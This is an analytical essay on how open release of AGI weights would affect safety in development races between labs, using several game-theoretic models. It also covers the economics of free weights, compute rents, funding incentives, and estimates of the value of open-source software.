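Suppose *e* = 1, *μ* = 2, and two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 0.9. A's lead is 0.6, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If B's capability were 1.4 instead, A's lead would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster would be 90%. A's capability is the same in both cases, but it takes far fewer precautions when its rival is stronger.

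If neither team knew its own or its rival's capability, both would choose full safety and the chance of disaster would be zero. A small cut in safety would not seem worthwhile, because the rival is probably too far ahead or behind for the cut to change who wins. A team that learns its rival is close has a strong reason to cut safety. Learning that the rival is far behind can't produce an offsetting increase, because the team would already have chosen full safety without that information.

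The formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Race | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *μ* of 1 instead of 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge can lower the risk. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows everyone's. This is because a weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities takes risks even when no rival is close.

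### What open release would change

Open development would change four quantities in this model. Published research or weights help rivals catch up, so the lead Δ shrinks. Free weights might let more teams compete, which raises *n*, although the cost of compute limits how many could. Rivals would also learn more about each other's capabilities. Enmity would probably fall, because a team that expects to use the winner's AGI for free loses less by coming second.

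In the formula Δ/*e*, the two largest effects work in opposite directions. Openness makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If publishing cut Team A's lead from 0.6 to 0.1, enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.17 to keep A's safety unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues list shared technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, but they don't calculate how sharing would affect the lead.

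Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to calculate the value of sharing the prize. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a share *τ* of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. A firm's dislike of the money going to those causes is *d*, measured on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If *τ* is 80% and *d* is 0.5, enmity falls to a third of its old value, and a lead of 0.1 supports a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The prize is still worth 60% of its original value to the firms. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous.

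Publishing an AGI would also share the prize, so the result gives some support to openness. But unlike a windfall clause, which distributes money and leaves the technology with the winner, open release distributes the technology itself. If this happens before the race is over, it also shrinks the leader's lead.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, whereas real laboratories watch each other for years and can speed up or slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with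 its own capability at rate *α* and falls as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate *β*.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how much disaster risk lowers the value of racing.

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no stable arrangement in which they keep pace with safety exists.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer stable, and pacing is.
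- Between those values both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so two firms facing a hazard of 0.9 could settle into either pattern. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest system for a fixed time *L* before deploying it. A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only if *L* is short enough. Secrecy therefore makes this race more dangerous, whereas ignorance made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how far to cut their own safety. A firm that can respond later can use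 the information to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the long approach to AGI, and the one-shot model closer to a final sprint.

Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include open release, so its implications for openness can only be inferred. An openly run project would shorten the period of secrecy, but publishing only the finished weights of an AGI developed in secret would not. Fudenberg and Koh also point to outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, who can provide information without sharing the technology by monitoring a laboratory's unreleased systems and reporting on them.

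Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so. Being ahead tended to make them more careful, while falling behind kept them taking risks. This complicates the case against openness, because an open release that helps laggards catch up may make them less inclined to take risks, even as it worries the leader. However, the stakes in a laboratory game are tiny compared with those of an AGI race.

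### More racers and a shared disaster

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects risk. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

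Open release could make this race riskier by bringing in more competitors. It could also save each firm from repeating work that others have done, much like giving it more resources. In the model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm then has enough for both speed and safety. Free models might therefore reduce the risk when few laboratories compete and increase it when many do. This too is an inference, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analysed consolidation, limits on resources, commitments and public projects, but not open release.

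*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything and the other gets almost nothing, but if there is a disaster, each loses *D*, whoever caused it. When a player compares deploying now with letting the rival go first, *D* appears on both sides and cancels out. The players therefore rush even when deployment has negative expected value. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as *D* grows.

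Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the opposite result, with more danger encouraging restraint. The results differ because Tan's players assume that their rival will continue regardless, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lowers the risk for both firms, and its rival may also slow down once it catches up. Which model fits better depends largely on whether a pause by the leader would change what its rivals do.

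Tan finds two ways to eliminate the suicide region. A government could make the deploying player liable for damages of 2*D*, or the players could agree to give the loser a large enough share of the prize. Open release would resemble sharing the prize if the loser could use the weights. A country with no large data centres might gain too little from the weights to stop racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. States with nearly equal capabilities have the strongest temptation to race. A smaller advantage for the winner, which can mean that more of the benefit spills over to the loser, makes pausing rational even if a catastrophe would do less harm. Openness would both narrow the capability gap and shrink the winner's advantage,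 so its effects conflict in this model as they do in the formula Δ/*e*.

### A model that includes open source

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the only one of these models that treats open development directly. Three identical laboratories divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research, with safety research fixed at 5%. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. A single winner receives half of the industry's eventual value as a prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

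Slower research gives safety knowledge time to build up, so in Gan's calibration each extra month removes some of the total hazard. A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough of the hazard, an amount Gan calls the hurdle. For *N* racing laboratories, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of total value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3% a month for three laboratories. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25%. The hurdle is higher in a race because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and because speed can win it the prize.

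| Regime | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize goes to a random laboratory | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan then supposes that every laboratory immediately publishes its capability findings. They all share one frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest for the prize disappears. Research by any laboratory also changes everyone's progress and danger in the same proportion, so each laboratory weighs the two as the whole industry would. The hurdle falls to *r*, and the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. The number of laboratories also no longer matters, whereas in the closed race Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four.

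Armstrong and colleagues' formula seems to give the opposite answer because their teams can always break a tie by cutting safety. A leading team with no advantage over its nearest rival therefore takes no precautions if there is any enmity between teams. Gan's laboratories can't break a tie by hurrying, because their rivals immediately get whatever they gain. Together, the two models suggest that openness is most dangerous when it is partial, although neither model calculates that case. If releases come soon enough to keep rivals close, but late enough that hurrying still gives an advantage, laboratories can take few precautions without falling behind and have a strong reason to race.

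Actual releases are partial. Gan notes that laboratories publish after a delay and keep some research private, and that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Many releases also consist mainly of weights, which teach rivals less than published findings would. Another weakness is the assumption that the laboratories are identical. If one cared less about the hazard, the same equation implies that it would keep adding research after the others had stopped. The least careful laboratory would then set the pace for everyone, as Scott Alexander feared.

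The numbers are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the value of a head start so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but no value of *κ* fits the model to a chance below about 12%.

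### Publishing as a move in the race

Gan's result applies when every laboratory publishes. None of these models lets one laboratory decide whether to publish while its rivals keep their secrets, which is the choice developers face. Gan's figures for a laboratory that slows down alone are discouraging. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of compute they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. A lone publisher might achieve less, because its rivals could add its findings to their own.

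Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that publishes in the middle of the race lowers its own expected payoff. If Team A's lead falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and enmity stays at 1, its expected payoff also falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A team in third place can publish without affecting the leader's safety, provided the top two already know what it knows, because only the gap between those two counts. On this reasoning, open models some months behind the frontier do little to intensify the race at the front, but an open release at the frontier could intensify it a lot.

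A leader could instead keep its research private and promise to publish the finished AGI. Its lead would stay at 0.6, while its rival would have less to fear from losing. If the promise lowered the rival's enmity from 1 to 0.6, the leader could adopt full safety precautions. It would be better off as long as it gave up less than 40% of the prize by sharing.

The rival would have to believe the promise, however, and a company that had just built the first AGI might be powerful enough to break it. Bova and colleagues raise the same problem for windfall clauses, since the winner might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce them. The formula also omits everything that happens after the AGI is launched, including any harm that results if someone downloads a safely built AGI and removes its safeguards.

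## Economic models of free model weights

Even if an AGI's weights were free, someone would have to pay to train it and to supply the chips and electricity for each hour of its work. Economists have modelled both costs for today's AI systems, and their results depend heavily on how scarce compute is and what else the developer can sell.

### Why competing hosts cut the price

Most software costs almost nothing to run for one more customer, but an AI developer's inference costs rise with its sales, while its research costs are the same whether the result earns $100,000 or $100 million, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains. If output that sells for $1 costs 50 cents to generate, $100 million of sales brings $50 million of inference costs. Publishing the weights does not reduce those costs.

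Releasing a model's weights opens the hosting of the model to competition. Suppose a task costs a host $2 to run, including the ordinary return that keeps the host in business. A host that charges $5 will lose customers to one that charges $4, and the undercutting stops only when the price is close to $2. Training costs have no effect on this price, because the rival hosts never paid them. If the developer also hosts the model, it has to match its rivals' price, so it must recover the cost of training from some other source or write it off.

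Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects commodity prices at every layer that serves open models, because customers will have alternatives at each one. Mozilla's figures, reported in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, fit this expectation. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue. Faster or more reliable hosts can still charge a little extra, and a licence can reserve commercial hosting for the developer.

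### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an hour of AGI labour costs $2 in compute and a closed developer charges $20. Suppose also that nobody would pay $38 or more, and that each $1 off that price adds 5 million hours of demand a month. At a price of *P* dollars, users buy 5 × (38 − *P*) million hours a month. At $20 they buy 90 million, and no other price would earn the developer more. It makes $18 an hour over its compute costs, or $1.62 billion a month.

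Users benefit too, because much of the work is worth more to them than $20 an hour. In the table, the users' gain is what the hours are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Situation | Price per hour | Hours a month | Users' gain a month | Developer's margin a month | Compute owners' rent a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | $20 | 90 million | $0.81 billion | $1.62 billion | 0 |
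| Free weights, plentiful chips | $2 | 180 million | $3.24 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Free weights, chips for 120 million hours | $14 | 120 million | $1.44 billion | 0 | $1.44 billion |
| Free weights, chips for 90 million hours | $20 | 90 million | $0.81 billion | 0 | $1.62 billion |

If chips are plentiful, free weights lower the price from $20 to $2 an hour, and use doubles. Users gain $2.43 billion a month. Two thirds of that is margin the developer used to earn, and the rest comes from work worth between $2 and $20 an hour, which nobody bought before.

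Now suppose there are only enough chips for 120 million hours. Users want 180 million at $2 an hour, so hosts bid against each other for chips until the price reaches $14 and demand matches supply. The extra $12 an hour goes to the chip owners as rent, because hosts have to pay it to get the chips. If there are only enough chips for 90 million hours, the price goes back to $20. Users then gain nothing from the free weights, and the developer's entire margin passes to the chip owners.

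Free weights therefore remove the model owner's rent, but the supply of compute limits how far the price falls. The example overstates the transfer of rent to chip owners because it assumes that a closed developer, as the only buyer of compute for AGI work, can hold the cost of compute at $2. In practice, chip owners would bargain for part of the developer's margin, so they would already have some of this rent before the weights became free.

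High rents also encourage companies to build more chips and data centres, which would push the price back towards $2. How fast the price falls depends on factories and power supplies. It might not fall at all if one company controlled the compute. That company would face the same demand as the closed developer did, so it would also earn the most by charging $20, even if it had enough chips for 180 million hours.

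The users in this example are mostly employers, and their gain may come from wages that workers lose. Scarce chips protect some workers, because an AGI that costs $14 an hour is worth using for fewer jobs than one that costs $2.

Compute may not be the only scarce input. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) argues that an AI agent's value also depends on its connections to other systems, which gives cloud providers, software platforms and banks power over it. An AGI that can't open a bank account or query a company's database is worth less to its user, and whoever grants that access could charge for it.

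### Who would pay to train a model and give it away

A company that sells a complement to AI models, such as chips, can gain from making the models free, much as hotels gain from cheap flights. It may gain enough to pay for the training itself.

A chip maker has the most direct motive to pay for free model weights. In the same invented market, suppose one chip maker controls all the compute and one closed developer owns the only AGI. Each adds its own markup. The chip maker earns the most by charging $20 for an hour of compute, and the developer then earns the most by charging users $29. Users buy only 45 million hours, and the chip maker's profit is $810 million a month. If the AGI's weights were free, the chip maker would still charge $20, but users would no longer pay the developer's markup. They would buy 90 million hours, and the chip maker's profit would double. Having a free AGI in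 the market would therefore be worth up to $810 million a month to the chip maker.

The newsletter A Letter a Day explains Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight models by arguing that every dollar of rent a closed laboratory collects is a dollar not spent on chips. This oversimplifies, because closed laboratories are among the biggest buyers of chips, but their markup on top of the chip maker's own does reduce chip sales.

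A cloud company can give away a model and sell the service of running it, as Alibaba does with Qwen. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) summarises a 2025 economic model by Leisten in which this pays if the services are profitable enough and outside developers build applications that increase demand for them. But the cloud company needs some advantage over other hosts, or competition will remove its profit on hosting. An advertising company doesn't need to earn anything from hosting. It sells its users' attention, so a better or cheaper model can raise its income by improving the products they already use.

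*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a developer's choice between keeping its model closed for a while to sell access and opening it permanently so that outsiders can help improve it faster. Improvements are worth more to a company that owns many applications in which the model is useful, so a company with few applications prefers to sell access. A company that owns nearly all the applications gains little from outsiders because its own resources are so much larger than theirs. Companies between these two extremes are the most likely to open their models.

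Habibi also studied actual releases of language models and found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a new model for every 10 points by which it beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers of comparable models. These two findings have opposite implications for an AGI. It would probably have a large lead over existing open models, which favours keeping it closed. But it would also be useful in almost every business, so even the largest company would own only a modest share of its applications and might gain a lot from outside improvements if it opened the model.

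Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how much developers value those later improvements. They used data from Hugging Face to fit a model in which developers choose how far to open each AI system, and other companies then choose which system to build on. The immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. Jamison and Yu explain this gap by the long-term value of openness, since developers learn from what others build and use that knowledge in their next model. They inferred this value by assuming that developers choose sensibly, so it could also include mistakes or motives that the model leaves out. It might be small for an AGI, which could do much of the research on its successor without outside developers.

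Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubt that open knowledge will keep the market competitive. Their framework, which comes from innovation economics and has no equations, starts from the observation that neither patents nor secrecy will keep rivals from learning how to build leading models for long. But rivals lack other assets they need, including compute, the ability to serve many users, private training data, and the information that a large user base generates. They expect the companies that control these assets to dominate the supply of models and confine newcomers to building applications. They think the best hope for open models may be a "rogue" giant that releases them to weaken its competitors.

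The Chinese company Moonshot AI provides evidence both against and for this prediction. Its open model Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, came close to the best American models although Moonshot had raised far less money, so a newcomer could reach the model layer. But Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days demand had used up Moonshot's compute and the company had stopped accepting new subscribers. A developer without spare compute loses little by letting others host its model, because it can't serve those customers itself.

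### Openness as a way to win or lose customers

The worked example treats openness as all or nothing, whereas Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat it as a matter of degree and count documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. In the November 2026 version of their model, an incumbent developer supplies an AI model, a deployer adapts it into a product for the public, and an entrant offers a rival AI model in a second period.

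In the first period the incumbent chooses a high or low licence fee and a level of openness, *η*. The deployer then decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model. More openness makes adaptation cheaper, and a lower fee makes it more rewarding, so both increase *Q*.

The deployer learns as it works, which makes the incumbent's AI model cheaper to adapt next time. The strength of this learning is *k*. But whatever the incumbent has published also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt. In the second period both developers charge the low fee, and the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

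*kQ* ≥ *η*.

The left side measures the advantage of experience with the incumbent's model, and the right side measures how much the incumbent's disclosures help the entrant. The incumbent adopts one of three strategies. The table applies the formulas to illustrative values from Xu and colleagues, with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strategy | Learning, *k* | First-period fee | Openness | First-period effort | Second-period supplier |
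|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Entrant |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much. In Harvest, the incumbent therefore opens its model fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the deployer leave. With stronger learning, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and in Defend the incumbent does so by withholding information that would help the entrant. With stronger learning still, the incumbent switches to Dominate. It cuts its fee so that the deployer does more work on the incumbent's model and gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is now almost fully open.

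A law requiring full openness changes nothing under Harvest. Under Defend, it raises total welfare (the combined profits of the three companies plus the benefit to consumers). Under Dominate, it can produce what Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". At *k* = 0.26, the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough to make the deployer leave. The incumbent no longer has a reason to build loyalty with a low fee, so it charges 2.5 instead of 0.5. First-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the entrant's model is now easier to adapt, but total welfare still falls by about 3%.

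In this illustration, the trap appears only in a narrow range, when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267 (the highest value the model covers). At *k* = 0.20, where the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend, the same law multiplies welfare by about 2.7. Other values would give different results, and for some of them there is no trap at any level of learning.

The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model, since the incumbent then struggles to keep the deployer even without a law. It can also disappear if the incumbent's disclosures do little to help the entrant. And if the entrant has to pay to enter the market, a law that makes its entry worthwhile can raise welfare.

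An open AGI would probably weaken the trap further. Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent controls the price of using its model. If anyone could download and host the weights, the incumbent could not respond to the law by charging 2.5, because other hosts would undercut it. An AGI could also do much of the adaptation itself, including moving a product to a rival system, so a deployer's experience with one model would tie it less to that model. The trap applies better to laws that force developers to publish documentation and tools while they still sell access. Xu and colleagues' economic model also holds the quality of the AI systems fixed, so it can't be used to predict whether a law would discourage anyone from building them.

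*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and penalizes developers that fall short. In this model, a developer that publishes its system shifts the cost of running it to users and gains reputation, but gives up its share of revenue. It must also pay for documentation and safety work, which cost more for higher-performing systems. As performance improves, developers increasingly prefer to stay closed.

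Their formulas imply that penalties cannot always make a developer open its system. Suppose a system has a performance of 10, a closed developer that receives half the revenue, a running cost of 0.1 per unit of performance, and a reputational gain worth half the revenue. If the developer opens the system fully, it gains about 5.2 and pays 10. If it keeps the system almost completely closed, it earns about 4 before any penalty. A penalty above 4 would make it withhold the system altogether, since that costs nothing, and no penalty would make it open the system fully. If the system's performance were only 0.2, the developer would open it fully without any penalty. The exact figures mean little, but a rule that works for weak models could fail for an AGI.

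### Would free weights deter investment?

Kimi K3 prompted a public argument about who would pay for AI development if open models became dominant. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, although Ball personally supports open ones, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

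In that article Lambert sets out the economic reasoning and agrees with it. Strong open models reduce the margins that closed laboratories can expect, so they have less profit to reinvest. Investors also put a lower value on the laboratories' future and provide less money. Progress towards the most powerful systems then slows. The reference to communism also suggests that if private investors won't pay to train models that everyone gets free, the state will have to.

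Lambert thinks the slowdown would be good for society because it would leave more time to deal with new capabilities and reduce the power of any one company, while cheap open models would still spread AI through the economy. He and Ball disagree mainly about whether less investment at the frontier is bad, and less about whether free weights would cause it. Bostrom's concern about a rushed race is a reason to side with Lambert, while the prospect of large medical benefits from an early AGI is a reason to side with Ball.

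The size of the effect depends partly on how long a closed developer has before an equally good open model appears. In the worked example, the closed developer earns $1.62 billion a month. With the market to itself, it can recover about $6.5 billion of training costs in four months, or about $19.4 billion in a year. A shorter lag therefore limits how much a profit-seeking company will spend on training, even if that company never publishes its weights.

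Owners of complements could fund an open AGI, but they face a free-rider problem. Suppose ten companies each own a tenth of the scarce chips in the case where the price is $14. A free AGI brings them $1.44 billion a month in rent, or $144 million each. If training it costs the equivalent of $500 million a month, the ten would profit as a group, but none would pay for it alone. A company that owned half the chips would receive $720 million and would pay. Private funding for an open AGI is thus most likely when one company owns a large share of the compute, which is also when openness does least to spread income. Azoulay and colleagues' rogue giant fits this description.

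If no single company will pay, the state could, or several funders could share the cost. The ten chip owners could split it among themselves, and LeCun's proposal to pool training across countries would spread it in a similar way. Moonshot's success suggests that the cost need not be as high as American laboratories' budgets imply. Lambert notes, however, that catching up costs less than inventing the next approach. Companies that catch up cheaply may therefore depend on others that spend heavily on new approaches, and Ball's argument is about whether anyone would still pay for that work.

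If a government did step in, subsidising use could be a poor choice. Xu and colleagues find that a small subsidy for each use of a model can lead an incumbent to switch from Dominate to Defend, raising its fee by more than the subsidy and publishing less. With free weights and scarce chips, a subsidy would go to the owners of compute. In the example with chips for 120 million hours, if a government paid $3 towards each hour, users would bid the price up from $14 to $17 and be no better off. Paying for training or for more chips would avoid this problem.

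### Lambert's forecast for closed laboratories

Lambert expects open models to cut closed laboratories' margins but not to take over the top of the market. In early 2026 he predicted that the best closed laboratories would form an oligopoly, much like the cloud industry, with OpenAI and Anthropic each worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion within five to ten years. He expects open models to create more value in total but spread it over many companies with thin margins.

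His main evidence is how people use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming and other computer work. He argues that people who depend on them for a living will pay for the best one, because a small improvement is worth more to them than the money a cheaper one would save. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. Closed laboratories can also design the model, its software and its hardware to work together, while an open model has to run in many different settings. For routine tasks, he expects companies to choose an open model that is good enough and keep it, because setting it up is expensive.

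The forecast relies on closed models staying ahead. When Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert put open models three to five months behind, less than the six to nine months people had been debating, and still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies. But if an open AGI matched the best closed models, closed laboratories would have no better model to sell at a premium. They could still charge for speed, reliability and integration, though other hosts could compete on those too. To regain their pricing power, they would soon need a better model, customers whose work required it, and enough compute to run it. If chips were scarce, chip owners could take part of the premium.

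## Measurements of the value of open-source software

Economic statistics don't record the value of open-source software, the closest precedent for an AGI that anyone could copy and change for free. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services at their market prices, so a program with a price of zero adds nothing to it directly. If a company replaces a $1,000 database licence with a free program that works equally well, recorded software spending falls by $1,000, although the company has lost nothing. The benefit may later appear as higher profits for the company or lower prices for its customers, but nobody can tell how much of either change came from the free program.

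One way to value open-source software is by what it cost to produce. A paper summarised by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that the United States invested $37.8 billion in open-source software in 2019, and that replacing the accumulated stock would have cost $74.3 billion. Production cost is a poor measure of benefit, however, because a program that took a year to write could have one user or a billion.

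### From $4 billion to $8.8 trillion

The best-known attempt to take use into account is *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. The paper starts with two datasets on which companies use which packages. According to The Decoder, Census II covers open-source code that goes into companies' products, and data from the firm BuiltWith covers code that consumers interact with on companies' websites.

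Hoffmann and his co-authors then estimated the cost of rewriting each package. They counted its lines of code, converted the lines into hours of work with COCOMO II, a standard costing model, and priced the hours with global wage data. Rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion, or between $1.2 billion and $6.2 billion under other assumptions, according to the blog post *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (irvingwb, 2024).

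The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, comes from multiplying the cost of writing each package by the number of companies using it. A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users counts as $2 billion. On average, each dollar's worth of code is counted about 2,100 times. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, which is the basis for the paper's claim that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

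About 3,000 developers, or 5% of the total, wrote the code that accounts for 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value, according to Heise's *Harvard study*. A widely used technology can therefore depend on a small group of producers.

### Testing the larger figure

The $8.8 trillion estimate is based on the assumption that every company would write its own copy of every package it uses. Chad Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, objects in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024) that companies could also buy a replacement. If a free package disappeared, a vendor could rewrite it once and sell it to everyone. An appendix to the Harvard paper gives an estimate of $177 million for this case, with a single firm selling the replacement. Using that figure, Whitacre calculates that companies would spend only 1.00005 times as much as they do now.

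That goes too far in the other direction. Vendors who had spent $4.15 billion rewriting the code would need to earn at least that much from it. A vendor without rivals could also charge each customer almost as much as it would cost that customer to write its own version, which would push the total bill back up towards the trillions. Competition would bring it down again. Suppose several rival vendors each rewrote all the code and charged just enough to recover the cost:

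| Who rewrites the code | Total cost | Increase over the $3.4 trillion spent in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | $4.15 billion | 0.1% |
| Ten rival vendors | $41.5 billion | 1.2% |
| A hundred rival vendors | $415 billion | 12% |
| Every company that uses it | $8.8 trillion | 259% |

The middle rows are simple multiplication, not estimates from the paper. They suggest that the saving was between about $4 billion and a few hundred billion dollars if vendors competed, and more if they did not. These are also one-off costs compared with a single year's spending. Even if every company rebuilt its own code, it would only have to maintain that code the next year, not rebuild it.

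The $4.15 billion estimate of the cost of rewriting the code could be too low. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the researchers as saying that they underestimate the value because their data leave out operating systems, among other things. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes that counting lines of code also misses maintenance and non-technical work. The BEA figure for the American stock alone is eighteen times as large, although the two estimates cover different collections of software.

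The demand-side method would not work for an AGI. If training one cost $1 billion and 110,000 companies used the weights, the method would value them at $110 trillion, about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Without the open weights, hardly any of those companies would train their own AGI, and most would pay for a closed one or go without. A better measure is the users' gain, as in the earlier worked example of AGI labour.

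### Effects on growth and new companies

Other economists have looked for the effects of open-source activity on whole economies. In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019), Frank Nagle studied Circulaire 5608, a French rule from September 2012 that government departments should favour open-source software when buying or overhauling their systems. He compared the change in France's contributions to GitHub, the main site for open-source projects, with the change in 20 other European countries over the same period. He also built a "synthetic France" from a weighted mix of those countries. Before the rule, France averaged 20,656 contributions a month and the synthetic France 20,659.

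After the rule, contributions from France exceeded the level predicted from the comparison by at least 50,000 a month. Paying developers for this work would have cost roughly $20 million a year, on the cautious assumption that each contribution was one line of code. Italy passed a similar law a month earlier but never enforced it, and Nagle found no measurable effect there. This makes it less likely that a general European trend explains the French increase.

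Nagle's estimates of the wider benefits are less convincing. He attributes 23 to 42 extra IT start-ups a year to the rule, compared with 229 founded in France in 2012. That is plausible, since free software makes a technology company cheaper to start. But he uses the same approach to attribute 42,000 to 90,000 extra IT jobs a year to 883 new GitHub contributors, or 48 to 102 jobs each. He replies that the full number of contributors is larger, because GitHub does not host every project. Some other change in France after 2012 could also have raised employment. Nagle also reports that more French firms adopted open-source software, but the direct comparison with other countries showed no significant increase, and the positive result appears only when he adds a step that links contributions to use.

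*The Impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on Technological Independence* (2021), a study by Knut Blind and colleagues for the European Commission, estimates that companies in the European Union invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that the European economy gained €65 billion to €95 billion from it. A 10% increase in contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP each year and, according to *The Geography of Open Source Software* (2021), about 600 technology start-ups. Blind and colleagues put the ratio of costs to benefits at just above 1 to 4, far below the 1 to 65 that the investment figure implies, so the €1 billion presumably leaves out much of the cost. Estimates like these also have to account for growth increasing open-source contributions, since richer countries employ more programmers.

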